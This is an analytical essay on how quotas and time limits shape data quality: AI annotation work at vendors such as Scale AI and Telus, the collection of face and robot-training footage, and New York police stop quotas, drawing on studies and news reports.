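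In the same survey, 69 per cent of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of these, at least a third of the whole sample, said it was often too short to do the task accurately. The organisers recruited people through social media and workers' networks, after a trial run with union members, so workers with complaints were probably more likely to take part. The survey shows that many annotators feel rushed, but not what proportion of the industry does.

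A time limit can reduce pay for work that is nominally paid by the hour. In the interviews, a worker at the vendor Telus described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video was three hours long. Someone who took ten minutes would be paid for five. At $14 an hour, a rate Telus workers reported, that person would effectively earn $7 an hour for the task. If the company pays only for the minutes worked, someone who finishes in three minutes earns nothing extra for being fast.

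Some time limits are stricter because workers who miss them lose some or all of their pay. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews, mostly with people who wrote prompts for chatbots or judged their answers, describes such limits on Outlier, a platform owned by the American vendor Scale AI. Workers who ran out of time could continue at a reduced rate, but on some projects they received nothing if they still hadn't finished when the extra time ended. One worker spent two hours reworking a document but ran out of time before finding the last error the system had flagged. These rules give a worker with a minute left a strong reason to submit anything the system will accept.

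Google's contractors have complained about time limits for several years. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* cites a Bloomberg report that people who rated answers from Bard, Google's early chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes. In 2025, the Guardian spoke to ten of Google's AI trainers. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes the newspaper's account of a woman at the vendor GlobalLogic whose allowance fell from 30 minutes per task to 15 after about six months. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate a response of about 500 words. Most people can read 500 words in two or three minutes, so nearly all of the lost time would have to come out of fact-checking.

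Workers in Kenya described speed and accuracy targets that rose together. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) is based on interviews and a survey sent to Telegram and WhatsApp groups, and it does not give the number of respondents. Most of the workers it quotes were content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules. They said that the number of tasks they completed per hour affected their bonuses, shifts and contracts. A moderator from Tigray, in Ethiopia, said that having to make quick yes-or-no decisions about ambiguous posts on the war there had hurt his scores and bonuses. Platforms can use such decisions to train automatic filters, but the article does not show that any of these decisions were used this way.

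These accounts come from people with reason to be unhappy, and none of them includes a check of the workers' labels. But workers for different companies on three continents give similar descriptions of fixed time limits for tasks that vary widely in difficulty, and of lost pay or standing for those who exceed them.

### A vendor's case for hourly pay

Some vendors share the workers' concern about haste. Mercor, a company that supplies annotators, advises clients in its guide *Incentive Structures* to pay by the hour, at least at the start of a project. Mercor warns that annotators paid a fixed sum per task rush through the instructions, do as little as they can get away with, and choose the easier and shorter tasks. A client can pay more for complex tasks, but the instructions for AI projects change so often that the rates soon go out of date.

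Mercor accepts that people on hourly pay have little reason to work quickly, and suggests that clients monitor how long each annotator takes. It also discusses mixed pay schemes. A bonus for each task raises output but encourages haste unless the work must also meet a quality standard. A cap on paid time per task stops people from dawdling but discourages them from taking complex tasks that would exceed it. The Telus rule is such a cap.

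Mercor argues that saving 10 per cent on each training example is trivial compared with the cost of retraining a model because the data was poor. This is plausible for an expensive model, but Mercor gives no measurements of quality under either system. It also charges clients a percentage of the annotators' pay, so it earns more when they take longer.

Job advertisements often state an hourly rate. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. An advertised rate is a poor guide to the job's pressure, because the employer may also limit the paid time per task.

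### Scale AI and the "Bulba Experts"

In June 2025, the business magazine Inc. reported on internal Scale AI documents about "Bulba Experts", a programme that supplied training data for Google's AI systems and was supposed to employ specialists (summarised in Landymore, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*). Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what the documents called "spam": gibberish, false information, and explanations written by GPT models.

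Former contractors told Inc. that many of these people were paid anyway, because there were too many for Scale to catch. Some who were caught came back using software that hid their location. A former manager who reviewed contributors' work said that Scale ran no background checks and did not verify the degrees that clients required. The team that assigned contributors to projects once sent this manager's group 800 spammers, who spammed every task.

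Scale's countermeasures were crude. It told supervisors to use ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect text written by ChatGPT. In various memos, it also called for rejecting or removing contributors from countries including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, which would have excluded honest workers along with spammers.

Scale disputed the report. Its spokesperson, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that the story contained "so many inaccuracies, it's hard to keep track", and that the company's safeguards caught and removed spam before customers received any data. *AI Management* (2025), a blog post about the story, quotes Inc. asking whether unqualified workers had at some point muddied Google's data. Landymore also wonders how much gibberish ended up in Google's models, but offers no evidence that any did. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can receive a lot of spam and still remove most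 of it before delivery.

Landymore describes documents and interviews that point to weak vetting and too few reviewers. He mentions no quota for contributors and doesn't say whether they were paid by the task or by the hour. One former contributor said "people made so much money", which suggests that bad work paid well, but that could happen under either pay system. The case shows that fabrication can spread when checks are weak, but it isn't evidence that quotas cause it.

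Pressure on the company to deliver volume may still have played a part. Landymore presents the episode as a sign of Scale's struggle to meet the demands of a very large client. A vendor that has promised more data than its qualified staff can produce may bring in people it hasn't checked, even if none of them has a personal target.

### Answers written by chatbots

The model-written explanations at Scale are part of a wider problem, because people paid to provide human writing or judgement can now use a chatbot for nearly any task that involves text. In an early study from 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues used a text classifier and keystroke records to estimate that 33 to 46 per cent of the Mechanical Turk workers they studied used language models to summarise texts.

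In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin paid 250 people to fill in a survey about drones and privacy, and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They suspected AI use by anyone who copied a question and pasted in outside text of at least ten words, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using AI. They suspected 4 of the 50 people (8 per cent) who took the standard five-minute survey on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and 41 of 49 (83.7 per cent) on Mechanical Turk.

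The gap is so large that the choice of platform clearly matters, but the exact figures are less certain. Xu and Malkin had no independent proof of who had used a model, and some Mechanical Turk workers may have ticked the box admitting AI use without reading it. About 40 per cent of the workers there also had closely related internet addresses, so a few people may have been running many accounts.

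Suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant. Doubling the survey's length and pay did not lead to more suspected use on Prolific (1 person of 50). These results don't support the idea that people use chatbots to save time. People may instead use them to save effort, or work on other jobs while the chatbot writes. The participants had no quota, so the study doesn't show what people would do if they had to submit fifty answers a day.

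The practice is also difficult to prevent. Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk and estimated that at least 27.5 per cent of participants may still have used a model. Blocking pasting may also lead workers to write worse answers, since 29.4 per cent of responses were plainly useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

Researchers who collect data for AI often encounter model-written answers from crowd workers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 38 had done so to train machine-learning models and 58 to evaluate models' output. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed model-written answers, and the true number who received them is probably higher, since the most experienced researchers noticed them more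 often. Six of the 44 kept the answers in their data without any special treatment.

Commercial AI training has the same problem. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026), a news item about a 404 Media report, says in its headline that OpenAI's trainers "cheated with AI".

### What the checks catch and miss

Besides having senior staff review the work, vendors can give the same item to several annotators and look for disagreement, or mix in test items whose answers they already know. Both methods are good at catching people who click at random. On a yes-or-no question, a random clicker agrees with a careful colleague only half the time and fails about half the test items.

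Checking whether annotators agree is a bad way to catch those who save time by always giving the answer that is usually right. Suppose 5 per cent of street images contain a pedestrian, and two hurried annotators answer "no pedestrian" every time. They agree on every image and are right about 95 per cent of them, but they miss every pedestrian. Two careful annotators who are each right 97 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, agree on only about 94 per cent, so a manager who looked only at agreement would rate the hurried pair higher.

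Vendors can catch annotators who always give the default answer if they choose test items well. An annotator who always answers "no" when asked whether an image contains a pedestrian will get only half of the test images right if half of them contain one. If the test images are a random sample of the whole set, where about 5 per cent contain a pedestrian, the same annotator will score about 95 per cent and may pass.

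Shared shortcuts cause similar trouble when the answer is a piece of text. Two annotators who use the same chatbot may agree because they have copied the same mistake. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected chatbot answers were more similar to one another in meaning than the other answers. They were also longer and more polished, so a reviewer in a hurry might well prefer them. A vendor cannot rely on speed to find them either. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed model-written answers had taken unusually fast work as a sign, but the suspected chatbot users in Xu and Malkin's survey were, if anything, slow. Later statistical screening can find some of these patterns.

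Checks can also penalise good work. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 31 per cent of respondents had been suspended, most of them without pay. One Outlier worker, who suspected that an automated system was responsible, lost access for three months before a manager stepped in. Another, an expert in business, said a reviewer without that expertise had marked down a correct response. The worker said managers often preferred not to deal with appeals and advised people to raise their average by submitting more good work.

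## What happens when faces and movements are recorded to a daily count?

People who record faces or movements decide, at least in part, whose face or which room goes into the dataset, whereas annotators usually label images that somebody else has chosen. A collection quota gives the people recording a reason to pick whoever agrees quickly or whatever is nearby, much as a police officer with a target for stops might. The dataset can then cover a narrower range of people and places.

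### Google's face scans

In 2019 Google was using contractors from the staffing firm Randstad to collect 3-D face scans for the security features on its devices. The New York Daily News reported that October that the contractors had a daily quota of scans and were told to look for people with darker skin. They offered a $5 gift card for each scan. Former workers said they were told to approach homeless people and students, and to mislead them about the recording.

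Google's stated aim was fairness. The television station WTSP noted in its report on the case that facial recognition has difficulty with darker skin. Scanning more people with darker skin is an obvious remedy. In a statement, Google called greater inclusivity in its products "important and necessary".

After the City of Atlanta demanded an explanation, Google suspended the programme and investigated. In November it said that contractors had violated its training, scripts and policies on voluntary studies, and that future collection would take place only on Google sites. The former workers, however, had described following instructions. Google did not say which allegations were true or whether the quota had contributed to the misconduct.

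The quota is a plausible motive, since a $5 card is worth more to someone with no money, and a person who asks few questions takes less time to scan. But nobody has compared these contractors with others who had no daily quota.

### How a balanced dataset can miss a whole group

The instruction to seek darker skin worked like a group quota, which improves representation only for the feature it covers. Suppose a company wants 1,000 face scans, half of them from people with darker skin. It also wants half from people under 30 and half from people over 60. Its recorders could meet both requirements by scanning 500 people under 30 with darker skin and 500 people over 60 with lighter skin. The dataset would look balanced on skin tone and on age but include no one over 60 with darker skin.

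The company could close this gap by asking for 250 people in each of the four combinations, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Three skin tones, four age groups and two settings (indoors and outdoors) make 24 combinations, or 1,200 scans at 50 per combination. Some combinations will be much harder to find than others, and a recorder with a daily quota will probably leave those until last.

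Students are mostly young, and people scanned on the street are mostly in daylight. If Google's contractors relied heavily on both groups, their scans may have filled the gap in skin tone but left gaps in age and setting. This is an inference, because Google's statement doesn't break down who was scanned or measure how the scans affected its face recognition.

Consent also complicates coverage, because some people refuse when recorders explain honestly what they are doing, and those people may differ from the ones who agree. Deception might improve coverage by bringing some of them into the dataset, but it means recording people who never gave real permission. Google's move to its own sites makes consent easier to supervise but limits participants to people who can and will travel there.

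### Four usable hours in an eight-hour shift

Robot developers need recordings of movement, and they often count these in hours. Tesla employs data collectors to train Optimus, its humanoid robot. Business Insider reported in November 2025 that the collectors had to produce at least four hours of usable footage in each eight-hour shift and often repeated a single action for weeks.

Tesla's methods have also limited who can record data. Its 2024 job listings offered up to $48 an hour to wear motion-capture suits and virtual-reality headsets, but applicants had to be between 5 foot 7 and 5 foot 11 to use the equipment, Fortune (2024) reported. That excludes most women. The project relied heavily on suits and headsets until June 2025 and then turned to cameras, according to eWeek's *Why Tesla's Robot Optimus Has a New Training Strategy*. The narrow height range probably matters less here than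 it would for face scans, because a robot needs to handle different objects and rooms more than it needs to learn from people of different sizes.

Tesla's quota counts only "usable" footage, which sets a basic standard for quality but doesn't require variety. Suppose it takes 40 minutes to move to a new workstation and set up the equipment. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, a collector who must record four hours of footage has time for six moves, and one who must record six hours has time for three. A higher quota would therefore leave time for fewer settings, even if the collector wanted to visit more.

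At Tesla, the repetition may come from the training plan rather than the quota, since workers who repeat one action for weeks are presumably doing what their managers assigned. It may also suit the robot's intended job. TechSpot describes collectors in Fremont, California, who wear helmets with several cameras while doing routine manufacturing tasks, and a plan to train Optimus in Tesla's Texas car factory. A robot that will work at one station on a production line needs much less varied training data than one that will work in strangers' kitchens.

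### Replica kitchens and one towel

Chinese robot companies have relied heavily on *teleoperation*, in which a worker steers a robot through a task while a computer records the robot's movements and what its cameras see. Local governments have set up dozens of training centres for this work. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026), which draws on reporting by the technology publication Rest of World, describes workers in headsets and exoskeletons repeating actions such as opening a microwave hundreds of times. According to eWeek's *China Opens ‘Robot Schools’ to Prepare Humanoids for Work, Home Tasks*, a project leader at Data Fusion Technology said workers may repeat a single action up to tens of thousands of times.

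The centres try to provide variety by building copies of real places. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025) describes a centre with 16 full-scale scenarios, in areas including manufacturing, smart homes and elderly care. Robots can clearly learn something from repetition in such rooms. According to eWeek, some centres report success rates of 95 per cent on tasks that seemed nearly impossible for humanoids a few years ago. But if the centres tested the robots in the rooms where they had trained, the figure is weak evidence of how they would perform elsewhere.

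The recordings can become narrow, as they have at a studio in southern India where the AI data company Objectways has workers film themselves doing chores in fake furnished apartments. *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026), an AFP report published by Dawn, describes a 21-year-old engineering graduate who spends the day folding towels on a bed. She makes around 90 videos a day, each about four minutes long, for a total of six hours of footage, and uses nearly every possible spot on the bed. After several thousand hours of filming, the studio changes the wallpaper to give clients variety.

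### Paid to film at home

By 2026, companies were also paying large numbers of people to film themselves in real homes and workplaces. In October, Hadid (2026) reported in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* that men and women across the country were recording domestic jobs for developers. In Bengaluru, the staffing company Instawork pays market vendors to wear head cameras while they work. Kava (2026), in *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*, describes a grocer whose camera records him sorting stock and taking money from customers. Such footage contains interruptions and clutter that a studio would have to invent, but it records customers who may not know what the camera is for. The same project has similar jobs in private Airbnbs.

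Although homes differ, footage from any one home soon becomes repetitive. Rest of World interviewed Gao Bo, a mother in Shandong province who films herself doing chores for six hours a day at 20 yuan an hour. Her flat is now spotless because she cleans it every day, so her later videos probably show her wiping surfaces that are already clean. That is poor training for a robot that will have to clean dried food off a hob.

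Hu (2026), in *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots*, reports that one of the most productive collectors gathers more than 200 clips a day in a home. Over an eight-hour day, that is at least one clip every two minutes and 24 seconds, which leaves little time to go anywhere else.

A target for total hours does not determine how many homes a dataset covers. JD.com plans to gather 10 million hours in two years. Those hours could come from 600,000 people, or from about 3,300 who each filmed for six hours a day, as Gao does, on 250 days a year. The smaller group would film in far fewer kitchens. JD.com does appear to want variety, since it has also recruited workers at a care centre for the elderly and on a kiwifruit farm.

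### More rooms or more repetitions

The best evidence on whether this matters comes from *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024). In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task many times, and a model learns to predict their movements from camera footage. The trained model, or *policy*, then controls the robot. Lin and colleagues asked whether more demonstrations or more varied ones would better help a policy work in unfamiliar places.

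Researchers recorded people using a hand-held gripper, with the same kind of fingers as the robot's, to pour water and place a computer mouse on its mat. In one experiment, they collected about 120 demonstrations in each of 32 settings, with a different object in each setting. They then trained policies on between 1 and 32 of these setting-object pairs, using anywhere from a small fraction to all of each pair's demonstrations. They tested the policies in eight new settings with new objects, and a person scored each step of the robot's attempts.

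Adding pairs improved the scores substantially. With many pairs, more demonstrations of each soon stopped helping, and policies trained on a quarter of the demonstrations did about as well as those trained on all of them. A related experiment varied only the setting, and more settings helped even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Keeping that total fixed makes this the fairest comparison for a quota.

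Lin and colleagues found that the shortfall from a perfect score followed an approximate power law:

1 − S = βXᵅ

Here S is the score, from 0 to 1, and X is the number of pairs. The constants β and α come from fitting the results, and α is negative, so the shortfall shrinks as X grows, but slowly. With 32 pairs, the policy for placing the mouse scored about 0.93, and the researchers predicted that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, 37 times as many. They found no clear law of this kind for the number of demonstrations when the number of pairs was fixed. Performance rose quickly, then levelled off at about 400 demonstrations for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32.

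Those totals all work out at 50 demonstrations per pair, which the researchers recommended for tasks of similar difficulty. They tried it on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, with 32 pairs each. Four people gathered all the data in one afternoon. In places where no data had been collected, the robot then succeeded in 87.5 per cent of attempts at folding a towel and 90 per cent at unplugging a charger.

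Lin's team collected 3,200 demonstrations in an afternoon, or 800 per person, so variety need not make collection slow. The gripper they used is portable and needs little setup. Chinese companies now recruit people to record with the same kind of device in homes, supermarkets and factories, for around 20 yuan an hour or 200 yuan a day, according to The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data*. Whether these collectors move around as much as Lin's team did will depend on what their employers count.

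### From the experiment to the studio

The towel folder in India passes the recommended 50 videos per room a little over halfway through her first day. If the studio changes its wallpaper after 3,000 hours, its workers will have made 45,000 four-minute videos by then. Even spread over ten rooms, that would be 4,500 videos in each, 90 times the recommended number.

The comparison is rough, however. Lin and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of four simple tasks, and they expected tasks needing more dexterity to require more demonstrations. Developers may use the Indian videos, perhaps combined with footage from other companies, to train a general model on many tasks at once. A video of bare hands also gives a robot less direct instruction than a recording from a gripper, so a robot may need more videos to learn the same task. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University,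 told Rest of World that using such footage to make robots work anywhere was "just very unproven".

The claim that collection quotas harm robots is therefore an inference. Lin and colleagues measured what happens when demonstrations lack variety, but their collectors had no quota. The reports from Tesla and India describe counts and repetition, but don't compare the resulting robots with others trained on the same amount of more varied footage. A developer could make that comparison, but would need to run the robots in unfamiliar places, because Lin and colleagues found that a policy's error on held-back recordings often did not correspond to its real-world performance.

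An employer who wanted variety could include it in the quota. Requiring 50 recordings in each of two new rooms a day would produce 100 a day, only slightly more than the towel folder makes now, and would cover 32 rooms in 16 working days. Collectors would then have a reason to move the furniture and call it a new room, so the employer would have to check that each room was actually new.

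## Do police stop quotas change who is stopped?

Police officers, like people who record faces, partly choose who ends up in the data. An American officer may stop someone on the street only on reasonable suspicion that the person has committed, is committing or is about to commit a crime. Deciding what is reasonable takes some judgement, and an officer who needs three more stops to meet a quota may accept weaker grounds for suspicion.

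### Stop records and what they leave out

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has released records of its street stops from 2003 onwards. After a stop, the officer fills in a form with the time and place, a description of the person, the reasons for the stop and its outcome. Officers do not have to record a conversation based on less than reasonable suspicion, or an arrest for a crime they saw happen, so the data omit some of the encounters with the weakest grounds for suspicion and some of those with the strongest. The data also omit people whom officers noticed but did not stop.

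Cauley (2018), in *The Early Bird Gets the Worm*, analysed about 4.7 million of these stops, made between 2003 and 2016. About 6 per cent led to an arrest and another 6 per cent to a summons (an order to appear in court). If either outcome counts as a hit, the hit rate was 12 per cent.

Other researchers count a stop as a hit only if it turns up contraband, such as drugs or an illegal weapon. Departments also count arrests and summonses when they judge officers, so if a summons counts as a hit, an officer who is short of a target can turn a doubtful stop into one by writing a summons for something trivial. The officer can't honestly do the same when only contraband counts.

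### Ten strong suspicions and thirty weak ones

Suppose an officer's ten most suspicious encounters in a month would yield contraband 20 per cent of the time, and the next thirty only 3 per cent of the time. Without a quota, the officer makes only the first ten stops, but a quota of forty adds the other thirty.

| | Stops | Expected finds | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most suspicious | 10 | 2 | 20% |
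| Next thirty | 30 | 0.9 | 3% |
| All forty | 40 | 2.9 | about 7% |

The quota produces more finds, but each additional find takes about 33 stops, compared with five before. A department that looked only at seizures would think the quota was working. About 37 of the forty records now describe people on whom the officer found nothing, and thirty describe people the officer would otherwise have left alone. The officer still writes a reason for suspicion on each of those thirty forms, so someone who downloads the data can't easily tell them from the other ten.

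The example assumes that officers can tell who is more suspicious and stop those people first. If their suspicions were no better than chance, the quota would not change the hit rate, because each of the next thirty stops would be as likely to produce a hit as each of the first ten. A quota might even raise the hit rate of an officer who had been ignoring strong cases out of laziness.

### Pressure for numbers in New York

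The evidence that New York officers worked to quotas comes from recordings, labour disputes and a federal trial. In 2006, an arbitrator ruled against the city after a Brooklyn commander told officers to write ten tickets a month (Auerbach, 2017, *Does the New York City Police Department Rely on Quotas?*). Two years later, Adrian Schoolcraft and two other officers began secretly recording their supervisors. *The Effect of Police Quota Laws* (Edwards and Rushin, 2024) describes the Village Voice newspaper's 2010 report on Schoolcraft's tapes, on which supervisors in the 81st Precinct threatened officers who wrote too few tickets or stopped and frisked too few people. In another precinct, a recorded officer spoke of one arrest and 20 summonses a month and warned that the numbers would go up.

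New York already banned quotas for traffic tickets, and shortly after the Schoolcraft story the state extended the ban to arrests and stops. The NYPD's chief of patrol then told supervisors that the law explicitly barred them only from discussing specific numerical objectives or punishing officers for missing a specific number. The order on "performance goals" followed in 2011.

Federal judge Shira Scheindlin considered these goals in *Floyd v. City of New York*, a class action by people whom the police had stopped. In August 2013, she ruled that the department's stops had violated the Constitution. She found "abundant evidence" in the recordings that supervisors had pressed officers to meet numerical goals, and saw little difference between a quota and the kind of performance goal a deputy commissioner had described in testimony. She called the pressure "a predictable formula for producing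 unjustified stops", but wrote that goals might be appropriate once the department had an effective way of checking that stops were lawful.

The recordings and the ruling are strong evidence of pressure, but they don't show how many of the city's stops that pressure caused. Auerbach notes that most of the evidence concerns particular supervisors over short periods. In a 2016 survey by the main police union, 89 per cent of members said supervisors imposed quotas, but the union was campaigning against the practice. In a national Pew Research Center survey published in 2017, about 37 per cent of officers said their department had arrest or ticket quotas, and most of those officers described the quotas as informal expectations.

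### Working ahead of the monthly review

If officers work towards a monthly quota, their output should vary over the month. Cauley compared the first 14 days of each month with the last 14 in New York's 77 precincts, controlling for weather, daylight, holidays and day of the week. In the last 14 days, officers made 10.1 per cent fewer arrests, issued 6.9 per cent fewer summonses and made 3.3 per cent fewer stops that led to neither an arrest nor a summons.

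Cauley argues that officers build up their numbers early in the month because they can't predict how much crime they will come across, then ease off once they expect to meet their quota. But welfare payments also arrive mostly early in the month, and some recipients may spend them on drugs, which would give officers more people to arrest. Drug arrests did fall the most, by 13.6 per cent. Cauley looked separately at precincts where few households received benefits and found almost the same decline in arrests and summonses.

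Two other results suggest that officers were making less effort. An arrest late in the month was 4.1 per cent more likely to have started with a call from the public, which an officer can't easily ignore. Officers were also slightly less likely to stop very heavy people, who Cauley assumes are harder to detain.

These figures do not show the fall in quality that the forty-stop example predicts. Suppose 100 stops early in the month produce six arrests and six summonses. Cauley's percentages imply about 96 stops late in the month, with a combined 11 arrests and summonses. The hit rate falls from 12 per cent to 11.4, so stops were slightly more productive early in the month, when officers were working hardest towards their targets. But those targets counted arrests and summonses, and officers may have been more willing to issue a summons early on. Cauley's study is better evidence that the time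 of month affects how officers work than that it affects whom they stop.

Auerbach found a different pattern in parking and traffic tickets. Under the 2011 order, supervisors checked each officer's output on the 7th, 14th and 21st and rated it at the end of the month. In the 81st Precinct, where Schoolcraft had worked, officers wrote 6 per cent more tickets a day in the second half of the month in 2014 and 2015, although the number of collisions, a rough measure of traffic, did not rise. The difference between review periods disappeared after statistical adjustment, perhaps because some officers began writing tickets faster while others slowed down.

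Auerbach then modelled how each officer's ticketing responded to their position among colleagues in the previous review period. Officers five tickets below the precinct's median then wrote tickets at a rate 10 per cent above average. Those at the median wrote 20 per cent below average, and those five tickets ahead wrote 30 per cent below. (The published code compares officers with the mean rather than the median, and a few prolific ticket-writers would pull the mean upwards.) Auerbach calls this a "ticket race", in which supervisors can raise output by telling slower officers to catch up, without naming a number.

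Rotating duties could produce a similar pattern if officers spent one week away from traffic work and returned the next. Auerbach thinks this is unlikely because nothing suggests that schedules change on the review dates. But the model covers only one precinct and doesn't test whether the additional tickets were deserved. Tickets written by an officer who is behind can still be valid, for example when the driver did double-park.

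Cauley and Auerbach disagree about which half of the month is busier, but Cauley studied street stops across the city over 14 years, while Auerbach studied tickets in one precinct over two years. Neither study included a period without performance reviews for comparison.

### What changed when states banned quotas

A ban on quotas should help show what quotas do, if it removes the pressure to meet them. Edwards and Rushin studied the NYPD and ten state highway patrols. The ten patrols had recorded about 32.6 million traffic stops. Four of the states (Illinois, Michigan, Rhode Island and Tennessee) had introduced or tightened bans on ticket quotas between 2010 and 2015. The other six (Arizona, Colorado, Massachusetts, Montana, Ohio and Washington) had no ban.

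Edwards and Rushin measured how ticketing changed in the states with new bans and subtracted the change in the other six states over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected both groups. The remaining difference is an estimate of the bans' effect, but it can be misleading if something else changed in the ban states at about the same time.

After the bans, the share of stops that ended in a ticket rose by five to seven percentage points relative to the other states, from a base of about 44 per cent. The number of tickets per county also rose, but estimates of the increase range from 54 to 391 a month depending on the statistical method, so its size is very uncertain.

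Stops may also have become more productive. In Illinois and Rhode Island, the only states with usable data on contraband, officers normally found it in about six of every 1,000 stops, and the bans were associated with three to five more finds per 1,000. Edwards and Rushin acknowledge that this improvement is small in absolute terms, but it is an increase of at least 50% over the original rate.

However, the evidence for it is fairly weak. The rate counts finds per stop, not per search, so officers could have raised it by searching more cars without choosing them any better. Edwards and Rushin also reran the analysis more than 500 times with randomly chosen ban dates. The random dates produced an average increase of 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for the real ones, and the difference was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07). Much of the apparent gain may therefore have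 come from a trend already under way.

Edwards and Rushin analyzed nearly four million pedestrian stops in New York from 2004 to early 2023. They had no similar city for comparison, so they estimated separate trends for four periods: before the 2010 quota ban, after it, during the protests against stop-and-frisk that began in 2012, and after the *Floyd* ruling. In one model, stops grew by about 27 per precinct each quarter before the ban and by about 18 after it, then fell by about 125 a quarter during the protests. In a second model, stops were already falling by about 22 a quarter after the ban. In both models, the ban's effect was small compared with the drop that accompanied the protests and the trial.

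### Why the bans may have done so little

The first of Edwards and Rushin's three explanations is that the laws were narrow. Tennessee barred departments from judging officers "solely" by ticket numbers, so supervisors could still use them alongside other measures. Illinois banned ticket quotas but expressly allowed supervisors to count stops, arrests and written warnings. In the Illinois city of Sparta, day-shift officers had to earn 82 points a month, with two points for a ticket and one for a traffic warning. The state's supreme court struck the scheme down because it gave points for tickets, but it would probably have allowed a scheme that gave points for stops.

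A second possibility is that whatever replaced the quotas created at least as much pressure. Some departments post every officer's figures for colleagues to see. This can push everyone to do more, whereas busy officers can treat a low quota as enough. Edwards and Rushin imagine a force whose officers write an average of ten tickets a month. The busiest quarter of officers write about 20 each, and the least active quarter write fewer than two. A quota of five would make the least active officers write more, but some of the busiest might stop at five. Banning that quota could then increase the total number of tickets.

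Before the four states banned quotas, tickets rose until about the 20th of the month and then declined, as they might if officers relaxed after reaching a target. After the bans, tickets stayed mostly level until the last few days of the month. This fits the idea that officers had been working toward a target, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Weak enforcement is the third explanation. In most states, an officer or a union has to sue to enforce the ban, and few do. Tennessee made breaking its ban a criminal offence, but only in 2020, after the period the study covers.

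The data cannot show which explanation is right, or whether the result needs one. Edwards and Rushin could not confirm that the highway patrols had quotas, and a ban would have changed nothing where no quota existed. Some departments may also have changed their practices before the laws took effect. Three of the four state bans covered only tickets, so the study is better evidence about ticket quotas than about stop quotas. It gives good reason to doubt that passing a law ends the pressure, but it doesn't show that the pressure was harmless.

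### When stops fell for other reasons

*Stop, Frisk, and Assault* reports that recorded stops in New York fell from 685,724 in 2011 to under 50,000 in 2014. A drop this large offers another way to test whether the stops officers give up are the weak ones.

In the fall of 2013, the NYPD ordered officers to justify their stops in writing. *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* (Mummolo, 2018) compared stops after the order with the trend before it. The share of stops that produced evidence of the suspected crime rose immediately. Officers told Mummolo that they took the order as a sign of closer scrutiny and became more cautious.

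The 2011 order on performance goals was still in force, so managers apparently improved the quality of recorded stops without abolishing the goals. This fits Scheindlin's view that goals might be acceptable alongside proper checks. But if some officers responded by leaving weak stops unrecorded, the recorded hit rate would have risen more than the actual one.

The largest recent test came in 2020, when stops fell sharply at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and again during the protests over George Floyd's killing. Abrams, Fang and Goonetilleke (2023), in *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?*, found that contraband hit rates generally rose as stops fell. They ruled out several other causes, including changes in crime, the number of people on the streets and where police were deployed. They also found no sign that the fall in stops increased crime in the short run.

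*The George Floyd Effect*, a separate study of the period after the protests, supports this only in part. Arrests per stop rose in every place it covered, but contraband finds did not consistently improve, so making fewer stops does not guarantee better ones. The two studies may differ because they covered different places, since the earlier finding was only said to hold "generally".

Individual officers seem able to drop their weaker cases when they have a reason to. An arrest near the end of a shift usually means overtime, and *Professional Motivations in the Public Sector* reports that officers make fewer but better arrests then. This supports the assumption behind the forty-stop example. A quota works in the other direction, by penalizing officers for not acting.

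These findings don't directly measure the effect of a quota. In 2020 officers had reasons unrelated to targets to avoid contact with the public, and the stops they gave up may not be the ones a quota would have added. The results make it likely that a demanding stop quota lowers the hit rate, but they don't show by how much. A quota may also lead officers to record stops that never took place, which a study of real encounters cannot detect.

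### Race and place in the extra stops

An officer looking for easy stops will probably go where they are plentiful. In North Brunswick, New Jersey, police whistleblowers told a television station that colleagues went "hunting at the border" with the neighbouring city of New Brunswick. Many Black and Latino drivers use the roads there, and minor violations were easy to find. A Michigan state trooper said officers might also ticket minority drivers because they believed them less likely to contest it. Edwards and Rushin cite both accounts, but these are allegations and do not measure how many additional stops each group experienced.

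This habit can distort the data even if people in two neighbourhoods behave identically. Suppose the officer's ten strongest suspicions are split evenly between neighbourhoods A and B, and the thirty extra stops all take place in A because it is closer to the station. A then accounts for 35 of the forty stops and about 1.9 of the 2.9 finds. Anyone who mapped the finds, or trained a model on them, would conclude that A had nearly twice as much contraband as B. The hit rates would suggest the opposite, at about 5 per cent in A and 20 per cent in B.

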